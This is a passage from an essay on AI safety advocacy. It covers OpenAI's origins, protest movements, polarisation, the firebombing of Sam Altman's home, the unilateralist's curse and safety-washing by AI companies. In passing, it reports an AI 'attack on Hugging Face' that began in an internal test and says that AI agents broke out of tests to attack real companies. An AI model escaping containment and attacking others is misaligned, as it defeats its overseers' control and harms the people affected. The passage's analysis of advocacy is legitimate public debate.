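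The founders have also given other explanations. Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, a founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks). The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the tweet. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to their first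 funder.

None of these statements is neutral. Musk was suing Altman for abandoning the original mission, so it suited him to stress how much that mission had been about safety. Altman's tweet followed public criticism from Yudkowsky and was probably meant to sting. The 2015 email is better evidence because it was private and was written before the company existed, though Altman was also pitching an expensive project to a rich man who was known to fear AI. Not every founder became interested in AI through fear. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman traces his interest to a paper by Alan Turing that he read after leaving school, though he also recalls that at a dinner in August 2015 Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI".

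It is unclear whether they would have started OpenAI without the book. Altman has said that they spent 2015 discussing the idea, that the decision was "kind of coin flippy" and that they came very close to not doing it, according to Barchart's *We got very close to not starting OpenAI*. With a decision that close, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Page could all have been necessary, because losing any one of their influences might have changed the outcome.

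It is harder to say how much OpenAI sped up the race. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and the later departure of the people who started Anthropic, had sped up AI development when he had hoped to slow it (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He runs a rival AI company, as the judge in his lawsuit pointed out. Still, Google rushed out its own chatbot within months of ChatGPT, so OpenAI probably brought the race forward somewhat. But Google already had DeepMind, vast computing power and the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so some kind of race would probably have happened anyway.

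Some people in AI safety see it as a partial success that the founders of the leading AI companies had thought about the danger, because the companies might otherwise have had founders who never did. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, is more critical. He said that if people who were extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

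OpenAI's founders also knew the argument that they might be making things worse. Within a month of the launch, someone wrote to Musk that giving AI away freely might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied that the company could become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. A few weeks later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and by then fear of a rival had become a reason to hire faster.

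Most people who write about AI risk don't have readers like Musk. A letter to a local newspaper is very unlikely to lead anyone to start an AI company, and another one would change less now than OpenAI did in 2015. A government official who reasoned as Altman did would be more worrying.

### The inside game, the outside game and a popular movement

Private influence and public pressure can support each other. In animal welfare, one charity praises the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in meat grown without slaughter, while another campaigns against the company. The campaign gives Tyson more reason to talk to the friendlier charity.

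Until recently, almost everyone in AI safety worked from the inside, through jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks, with some success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules; the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited staff from leading companies; and parts of the European Union's AI Act. These successes were fragile. President Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Policies won in private have few defenders among voters when a government changes.

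In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht makes the most thorough case against a popular movement for AI safety, arguing that it would probably do more harm than good.

- Complicated arguments about losing control of AI will not fill a street, so causes that do, such as jobs or the environment, will gradually take over.
- A movement commits itself to particular demands, and its members see any change as betrayal. But the right policy on AI keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would now have an unworkable demand.
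- Campaigners for road safety can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the numbers tell them to. Nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction, so a movement that drifts off course has nothing to correct it.
- Politicians respond to public anger when they think it is spontaneous. If they learn that AI safety funders paid to organise it, they may dismiss all public worry about AI, including the part that nobody paid for.
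- Voters know little about AI safety, so they will judge its careful experts by its wildest protesters.

Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, the youth group that sponsored California's two AI bills and has also worked on laws against sexual images of children.

Alex McCoy, who leads work with left-wing groups at Humans First, reverses the argument about takeover. He told Transformer that AI safety will never outmatch the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with groups that have power of their own. He expects large protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which he calls "symptoms" of a few billionaires being able to do what they like. He thinks this is also why they can race towards superintelligence. On this view, a union member who wants a say over AI at work is already close to wanting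 a say over superintelligence.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI has a different reply, mainly to the point about changing demands. She thinks advocates should tell politicians what the public wants and why, and leave the drafting to specialists. In her view, "Pause AI" suits that job because it is easy to remember and unlikely to be misread, whereas "align AI" or "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. She also thinks the AI companies will explain AI to the public if people worried about extinction do not. Elmore admits the subject may become partisan, but expects that to happen whether or not her side takes part.

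Events since Leicht wrote in September 2025 have partly supported him. In the 2026 midterms, voters were angry about data centres, and few of them mentioned safety. But that movement didn't need AI safety advocates to build it. Extinction risk remained part of populist politics, and Bernie Sanders, who has a larger popular following than anyone else involved, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Both sides can also cite the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks the opposition to the ban succeeded because senators saw it as genuine. McCoy could answer that it was genuine because it was a coalition, in which child-safety campaigners, musicians and state attorneys general all had their own reasons to object.

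Leicht's argument about paid organising is his strongest, but it applies more to funders than to citizens. A large grant to set up "grassroots" groups could discredit real ones if reporters traced the money. A volunteer who rings her own senator is a real constituent, so there is nothing to expose. But his worry about campaigns being taken over does apply to her, because she may spend years on one that ends up focused mostly on electricity prices.

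### Could AI safety become one party's cause?

If one American party adopts AI safety, the other has a reason to oppose it, and laws then last only as long as their supporters stay in office. Elmore's nightmare is that Donald Trump says he wants to pause AI. People would quickly associate the phrase with him, and those who dislike him would start to defend faster development. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in this way and that AI campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a campaigner with long experience on the left, warns that the split is already happening and that a struggle like the one over climate would take too long.

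The parties are not yet fully split over AI regulation. Trump has resisted strict rules, and the backlash against data centres helped Democrats in November. But a Republican senator questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, the White House opposed a Republican Utah legislator's AI bill, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is a Republican. Campaigners on federal law need some Republican votes in the Senate, so they have a practical reason to keep the issue from becoming fully partisan.

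PauseAI US accepts anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their politics, but that may not be enough to prevent polarisation. McCoy's talk of unaccountable billionaires appeals to some Republicans but sounds left-wing to others, and a coalition that grows fastest among people who already dislike Trump will look partisan whatever its leaders intend. Campaigners could deliberately recruit from both sides, through churches and veterans' groups as well as unions, though their movement would probably grow more slowly. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on building coalitions, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception its author knew of.

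### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers and campaigners also object that extinction warnings take attention away from people AI already harms, including women whom strangers humiliate with fake sexual images and workers in Nairobi who earn a couple of dollars an hour to look at traumatic material. They add that talk of a future superintelligence flatters AI companies by making their products sound godlike. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has written that the dominant AI safety discourse often privileges "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised communities.

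Part of this claim is testable. If thinking about extinction drives out other worries, people who have just read about it should care less about present harms than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in their experiments with news headlines. They preregistered the studies, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting the data so that they could not pick out convenient comparisons afterwards. Each group in each study had about 900 people on average, enough to detect a fairly small drop in concern about present harms.

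In a survey experiment, headlines that raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe did not consistently reduce their worry about bias, lost jobs and false information. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. People seem able to worry about a new risk without worrying less about existing ones, at least for the length of a survey.

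However, critics also worry that extinction risk competes with present harms for limited resources. A parliamentary committee has limited time, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI cannot spend the same money on helping content moderators in Nairobi. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot show whether work on extinction risk takes these resources away from people facing other harms. Campaigners can largely avoid this problem by choosing demands that help with both kinds of harm, such as outside audits.

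The experiments also do not show that extinction is a good opening subject. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts their result but, like Seismic's staff, recommends starting a public campaign with what people already care about. A speaker can do that and still discuss extinction later in the same talk.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous two years or so. Within 48 hours police arrested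 two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation.

PauseAI replied that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It does not let members do anything illegal in its name. But anybody could join the chat group, and a volunteer organisation can't easily tell which of its many anonymous members is dangerous. In late 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of another group, Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence then too.

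The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he described burning down the companies' laboratories as the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The center said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learn that companies are risking their lives will reasonably want to shut the work down. Transformer reports no link between his remarks and the attack on Altman.

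One arrest cannot show whether warnings of extinction lead people to violence, and the suspect's motives are for a court to establish. But a person who sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may think that almost anything is justified to stop them. Transformer points out that the climate movement has told people for decades that their future is at stake without provoking a wave of attacks on oil executives, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. Both points are reasonable but not conclusive. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years may feel more desperate than someone worried about 2070, and the suspect had already found a peaceful group to talk to.

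Violence would also fail to reduce the risk. Burning one executive's house leaves his company's models, staff and rivals in place, and violent protests in the 1960s seem to have lost votes for the protesters' side. Speakers who describe the danger as extreme can say in the same speech that violence would not help. They should probably also avoid calling individuals murderers, since police found a list of home addresses.

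Many people with no connection to AI safety celebrated the attack online, much as others had made a hero of the man accused of killing the head of a health insurer in 2024. They seemed angrier about wealth and power than about the risk of extinction. This gives AI safety groups some defence against blame, although opponents can still use the suspect's posts to discredit them.

### Failed predictions and first impressions

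Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In 2026 he testified that it would be smarter than any human "as soon as next year", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). People who remember the earlier date may stop listening to him and may think less of everyone else who warns about AI, including those who never gave a date.

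Most serious warnings are about probability, which makes them hard to refute. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe each year. On that view, the chance of three years without one is 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so three such years are almost no evidence against it. But people remember slogans better than percentages. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies have since released far more powerful systems, and no catastrophe has followed. The letter did not predict one, but critics can still present it as a false alarm.

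Leicht cites the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a sign of how crude a popular message will become. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they chose the title because they believe it, and that softening it would be dishonest. Advocates who are less certain should not use it on a leaflet. Advocates can protect their credibility by including predictions that people can check soon. For example, events this year bore out warnings that AI agents might break out of tests and attack real companies.

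Advocacy could also backfire by making a bad first impression. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* points to research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best on the first attempt. If the public first hears about extinction from "those crazy fringe protestors", its author argues, people will already have made up their minds by the time they hear better arguments. Protests are also supposed to show people how many others share their opinion, which they can't do until many people have one, so campaigners should inform the public before they march.

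Several readers disagreed. One said that the claim came with no evidence and that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another remembered German protests over internet freedom and a railway station that were large almost from the start. An organiser conceded that the San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40 people. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory agreed that protest would not achieve much until the public knew more, but thought that PauseAI was helping to inform people. Gethin and Pons found little backlash against peaceful protests, but they studied causes that people already knew, and first impressions may matter more for an unfamiliar cause.

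### When a law gets in the way

A weak law can block stronger ones by making legislators think they have dealt with the problem, or by overriding them, as a weak federal law could do to stricter state rules. Whether campaigners should accept a weak law depends mostly on how much it would block stronger ones.

Suppose a strong law would reduce the risk ten times as much as a weak one, and campaigners who hold out for it have a 20% chance of getting it. If the weak law's reduction counts as 1 unit, holding out achieves 2 units on average (0.2 × 10). Taking the weak law achieves 2.8 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) if the chance of later replacing it with the strong one stays at 20%. It achieves 1.9, slightly less than holding out, if that chance halves, and 1 if it disappears. These numbers are invented, but campaigners for a real bill can also ask how much accepting it would lower the chance of a stronger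 law.

Technical details can also go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That threshold made sense when companies improved models mainly by training them with more computing power, but they have since found other ways to improve them. The act sensibly lets the European Commission change the threshold.

Even a pause, which most AI protesters demand, might backfire. If a law limited computing power, researchers could still find more efficient methods. Once the limit ended or someone broke it, a developer could combine those methods with far more computing power and jump suddenly to a system that nobody was ready for. Elmore takes this risk seriously but thinks the extra time for safety research outweighs it. One suggested safeguard is to raise the limit in small, scheduled steps.

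### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five groups separately consider a stunt, such as projecting a warning onto a senator's house, that would in fact turn a friendly senator against AI regulation. Each group has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea, so the chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The stunt goes ahead if any one group gets it wrong, so there is a 67% chance that it happens.

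The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can act alone for the whole group. The person who acts is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate of the results, and that estimate is often wrong. This can happen even when everyone means well.

The 67% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same blogs will often be right or wrong together, and if they always agreed, the chance would go back to 20%. For real campaigners, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

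Bostrom and his colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The groups can talk before acting and pool what they know. If they cannot talk, each can allow for the curse by asking why nobody else has done this yet, and act only if it is unusually confident. Each of the five would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4% to bring the overall chance of a mistake back down to 20%. The third option is to agree to defer, for example to a majority vote or to one member they choose.

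Each way of deciding also affects whether good actions go ahead. The table compares the methods for a harmful action that each group has a 20% chance of approving, a good action (80%), and a good but unconventional action (30%).

| Who decides | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action goes ahead | Unconventional good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group alone | 67% | Over 99% | 83% |
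| One group, chosen by lot | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 94% | 16% |
| All five together | 0.03% | 33% | 0.2% |

A majority vote suits ordinary decisions, where its main drawback is the time groups spend consulting, but it does badly on good ideas that most people in the field reject. Requiring unanimity is worse still. It reverses the curse by giving every group a veto, so the most pessimistic group decides for everyone.

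Campaigning in public about extinction was itself an unconventional idea a few years ago. When Elmore began calling for a pause in 2023, many people in AI safety told her that she would alienate the companies and embarrass colleagues in Washington. A majority vote would probably have stopped her. Whether that would have been a loss depends on who is right, Elmore or Leicht, but she could at least consider the objections before she went ahead, which a group that plans in secret and acts alone cannot do.

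## When does this work become safety-washing?

Advocates can also do harm through safety-washing, by helping companies look safer or more responsible than they are. This can happen without anyone lying. An organiser might sincerely praise a company for a promise it later drops, and outsiders may not notice that the company has dropped it.

Some accusations of safety-washing are fair, especially where a voluntary promise takes the place of a law. Others are lazy, and the weakest is the claim that companies invented the extinction risk to sell their products.

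### Where the word comes from

In 1986 the biologist Jay Westerveld wrote about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment. According to Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023), he concluded that the hotels often just wanted higher profits, and he called the practice greenwashing. A more extreme example is the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, reports that Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warns that his source is a book hostile to the company.

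Critics of the technology industry adapted the word to "ethics-washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on a group of 52 experts that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In slides for the European Parliament (2019), he defined ethics-washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He counted 23 people from companies and four philosophers in the group. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021), Metzinger was supposed to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, but industry representatives removed them. Even so, he called the guidelines the best in the world, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He evidently thought that the same document could be an improvement and a way to put off legislation.

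Vaintrob defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. One of Vaintrob's examples is a company that sets up a safety team and shows it off to journalists but gives it little power. Scholl had proposed the word to the AI safety community a few months earlier, in 2022, after a start-up described its plan to train AI to use every piece of software as the "safest path to general intelligence". Someone who worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembers hearing the word that year.

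Machine learning researchers also use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, asked whether standard tests of AI safety measure anything besides general ability. They combined the results of 26 chatbots on 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one ability score for each chatbot, then checked how closely the ranking by ability matched the ranking on each safety test. One test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, which many companies treat as a measure of safety, had a correlation of 78.7% with ability. The ability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. A company can therefore train a bigger model and announce its higher score on the preference test as progress on safety. It could not do the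 same with tests of whether users can trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, because the more capable models did slightly worse on those.

Ren and colleagues attribute safety-washing partly to public relations. They also say that people assume anything from a well-known safety researcher must be safety work, and that applicants describe ordinary research as safety research to please funders. Volunteers have no test scores to misreport, so the danger for them is that their work will improve a company's reputation.

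### Giving companies a good name

Some critics think companies gain respectability by funding the scholarship and conferences that discuss them. Green points out that Google, Microsoft and other companies fund leading conferences on fairness and privacy, as well as many scholars who write about technology ethics and often don't disclose the funding. He thinks this helps the companies influence whose opinions people hear, even if the money never changes anyone's findings.

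Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group as a graduate student at MIT, went further in 2019, writing that the discussion of "ethical AI" served Silicon Valley's effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Some readers objected that he had ignored the activists and scholars in the same field who were resisting the companies. The podcaster Jacob Haimes made a similar accusation about AI safety on a show with Igor Krawczuk, saying that its prominent versions are just branding or safety-washing and give the owners of AI systems finer control over them.

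An organiser who invites a company's safety researcher to speak could be doing a small version of this, and so could a blogger who praises a company's safety report. But if such work is improving the industry's public reputation, the effect is hard to see. By November 2026 two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do more harm than good. A company that wants to be liked also has better subjects to talk about than extinction, such as cancer research.

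The accusation is more plausible when it concerns a smaller audience. Engineers who worry about extinction may choose an employer for its reputation for safety, and officials may trust one company's advice over another's. Vaintrob worries that people misled in this way will work for harmful companies or support them financially.

### Supplying companies with staff

Courses and fellowships train people whom frontier developers want to hire, so the harshest critics of field-building think it speeds up the AI race. A recruit might work directly on more powerful systems. Even a recruit who does safety research might achieve little beyond making the company look careful.

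The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives a rough idea of how many worried people AI companies already employ. The signatories, all staff of these companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. According to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day the letter came out, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The list does not show how many of them had come through a course or fellowship, or what they would have done otherwise.

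Defenders of field-building reply that worried insiders can change their companies. Google's staff got the company to stop its military AI work in 2018, and OpenAI's staff pressured Greg Brockman into cancelling a $25 million political gift. But insiders can lose their jobs. Green describes how Google fired Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after objecting to a paper they had co-written about the harms of large language models. Journalists then found that Google had told researchers writing about sensitive topics to take care to "strike a positive tone".

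The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of staff power than it looks. Employees were hardly forcing it on reluctant bosses, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it (Fortune, 2026), as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared that signing even a moderate letter would hurt their careers.

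The Google and Brockman cases suggest that staff have power when many of them act together and the company cannot easily replace them. A fellowship graduate in a junior safety job has much less power alone. A programme that sends people to AI companies would be easier to defend if its participants also heard the case against working there.

### Money from the industry

Advocates need funding, and many of the people who worry most about AI have grown rich from it. Critics say this money shapes what advocates ask for, which can happen without anyone giving orders. Green notes that when only some members of a movement are willing to work with companies, those members gain influence because they can get funding. Companies can therefore shape a movement by helping the groups that already agree with them to grow, without changing anyone's opinion.

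Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, is the best case to examine. The PACs backed 10 winning candidates for Congress in November. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of its money by then and at most 40% after the second gift.

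In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the aims it shared with Public First Action:

- transparency rules for the developers of the most powerful models;
- opposition to federal laws that override state ones, unless Congress passes stronger safeguards;
- controls on exports of AI chips;
- rules aimed at AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The list contains no pause or ban on superintelligence, and a profitable AI company could accept everything on it. Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Anthropic denies that the policies are for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and it wants the transparency rules to apply only to the most powerful models. The critics'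 case is weak on transparency, because rules that exempt small developers are a poor way to keep them out of the market. It is stronger on export controls, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals as well as serving national security.

By July Anthropic went further, asking for governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. These powers would seriously constrain Anthropic, so it's hard to dismiss the proposal as safety-washing. But the power to block deployment would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. People who mainly fear what happens inside the companies would also want rules on development, and Anthropic's money may make that demand less likely to get attention.

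Secrecy is a problem too. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its first gift to influence federal elections, but said so only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Many newspapers reported that the money would help fund election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argues that this misunderstanding helped the group by making it look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, and may have attracted other donors.

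The restriction may also matter less than it seems. A nonprofit of this kind can spend money on elections as long as that is not its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for public education, the organisation could in principle spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections, though the real limit could be much lower, according to Transformer. Amodei and five other people at Anthropic had also given more than $2.2 million of their own money to the Public First super PAC by July, according to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026).

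Pull the Plug, a British protest group that disrupts industry events, started in January 2026 and has about 300 members. Its organisers say it has an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry, according to a press report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. It seems very unlikely that anyone would fund protests against technology executives to make the industry look good, but the donor could conceivably steer the group towards a rival's events or hope that disruptive protests will discredit calmer campaigns. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the same reporter that such tactics are "a golden opportunity" for AI companies. There is no evidence that the donor has these motives, and an ordinary employee who gave openly might well lose their job. But while the donor's name is secret, outsiders have to rely on what the organisers say about them.

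### Promises instead of laws

Metzinger mainly complained that companies use talk of ethics to postpone regulation. Green finds the same pattern in a 1970s meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California, which many people remember as a model of scientific responsibility. The biologists were frightened by calls for more public control of genetic engineering, so they kept its most controversial uses off the agenda and treated the rest as a technical matter that only they could judge.

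Anthropic's promise to pause is a clear recent example of how a voluntary commitment can fail. The company had said it would stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The new policy took effect 12 days after Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action. People who had recommended Anthropic because of the promise had been vouching for something the company could withdraw at any time.

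Anthropic can reasonably argue in its defence that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same point about competitive pressure. If this is right, companies will tend to abandon their promises just when keeping them becomes expensive, so advocates have reason to treat a promise as a draft of the rule they want and to keep asking for the rule.

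On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He chose this approach even though many people, including the companies, had been asking for federal and international rules, according to Formosa Deportiva's report. The companies could benefit even if they sincerely kept asking for laws, because they could show the accord to anyone who complained that there weren't any.

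*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to judge. It binds no company, and the signatories asked only for the tools to slow AI development later, if that became necessary. The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report nonetheless says that employees "are calling for a slowdown", which credits them with a braver demand than they made. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter in statements to Gold, Meta declined to comment and Google did not reply in time. The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee, Danny Sawyer, wrote that deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

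Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends the letter's caution. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that so many people signed because they could do so without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether to act yet. Encode, a youth group from outside the industry, helped to organise the letter.

Groups that want stronger demands have their own statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters include trade unions, religious organisations, ControlAI and Pause AI, and the organisations displayed at the top of its website include no frontier developer. A statement without company signatures can include stronger demands, but advocates can't use it to show legislators that the people building AI are worried too. They can use *Pacing the Frontier* for that, provided they quote it accurately and press the companies to say which limits they would accept.

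A company can also support a real law because of what it gets in return. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in California in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models as safe. Developers with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, focused instead on the conduct of private AI auditors. It would have had them enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. An advocate who sees a company backing an audit law should look for a reward like the one in SB 813, and ask how strict the inspection would have to be to justify it.

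### Warnings as advertising

Some sceptics think that warnings of extinction are a sales technique, because they suggest that AI is capable enough to do a company's office work. Others say that the warnings distract from present harms, or that big companies use them to persuade regulators that only big companies can be trusted with AI. Alexander (2026) describes all three versions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and calls them "clearly false".

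He first argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. In Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Next, he points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also thinks such a plot would be very stupid.

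These are good arguments against a conspiracy. Warnings also seem to be poor advertising, both to investors and to the general public, who have grown more hostile to AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told its investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to Formosa Deportiva. A company may say this to protect itself from lawsuits, but it would be an odd way to try to raise its share price.

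Alexander's arguments are weaker against the milder claim that sincere warnings can still be good for business. Altman believed in the danger in 2015 and also used it as a reason to start a company. A corporate customer may hear "our model is so good at hacking that we have restricted it" as a recommendation, whatever the company meant. Writers can avoid adding to the promotion by describing what a system did and who checked it, and leaving out the company's adjectives. This is no reason to stop discussing extinction, because companies would still have plenty of other ways to boast.

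### Do motives matter?

Many advocates would say that a policy's effects matter more than the motive behind it. Scholl guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels have a mildly positive effect on the environment, although hotels also save money on laundry. Anthropic might support transparency rules for selfish reasons, but the rules would still make other companies publish their safety plans.

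But a gesture can also do harm by preventing something more useful. Vaintrob argues that a company has less reason to do the work if a label already gets it the approval it wants. A voluntary promise, like a weak law, can also get in the way of a strong law. So the towel signs may be harmless on their own but still do damage if a city council decides because of them that it no longer needs a law on water use.

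Defenders of industry money add that advocates can take it and still win rules that bind the giver, but the best evidence doesn't quite show this. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and now has to obey it, as do OpenAI and Google, but this is an example of a company accepting a law rather than a group defying its funder. Public First's clearest successes so far are members of Congress, two of whom wrote state AI laws. They could vote for rules that Anthropic dislikes, but they haven't had the chance yet.

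### Four questions to ask

The cases suggest four questions for anyone deciding whether to help with an event, statement or campaign that has links to AI companies.

- What does the company give up? Anthropic's promise to pause would have cost it something only if it had kept it. Money, legal duties and published test results are harder to take back.
- Who pays? Pull the Plug's members don't have to refuse the money, but they can't judge a donor whose name they don't know.
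- May the people who speak for the project criticise whoever pays for it? Google's Ethical AI team could not do so safely.
- Can anyone outside check? Nobody has an agreed measure of how safe an AI company is, as they do for carbon emissions, so outsiders need specific promises that they can compare with what the company did.

Here are the answers for the White House accord and for Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

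| Question | White House accord | Gifts to Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company give up? | Little, since no court can enforce the promises | $40 million, and some freedom if the group's proposals become law |
| Who pays? | Probably the companies, if they hire their own auditors | Anthropic for up to 40%, and other donors |
| May the speakers criticise the payer? | An auditor who does so could lose the contract | Anthropic's announcements neither forbid nor protect criticism |
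| Can anyone outside check? | Only if the companies or auditors publish the results | Partly, though Anthropic disclosed its restriction only when a reporter asked |

The companies should go ahead with the accord's audits, because a good auditor might find a dangerous flaw. But anyone who presents the accord as a reason to stop asking for laws is safety-washing, whether they work for the White House or write a blog. An advocate could avoid this by praising the audits and, in the same article, asking Congress to make them compulsory and public.

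Public First Action is a doubtful case. Anthropic has given substantial money to support rules that would bind it, which is far more than most greenwashing companies do. The group does worse on the questions about criticism and disclosure. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2022), Elettra Bietti warns of the opposite mistake to ethics-washing, "ethics bashing", in which scholars and policymakers treat all talk of ethics as a trick. Writing off every project that takes money from an AI company would be a similar mistake.

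Public First Action could remove much of the doubt by publishing the terms of Anthropic's gifts and stating that it is free to oppose the company. Volunteers would learn more if a legislator proposed a strong safety law that Anthropic opposed, such as limits on training new models. They could then see whether the organisation campaigns for the law, campaigns against it or stays quiet, and whether it can explain its choice without repeating Anthropic's reasons.

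## What should a person without specialist skills do?

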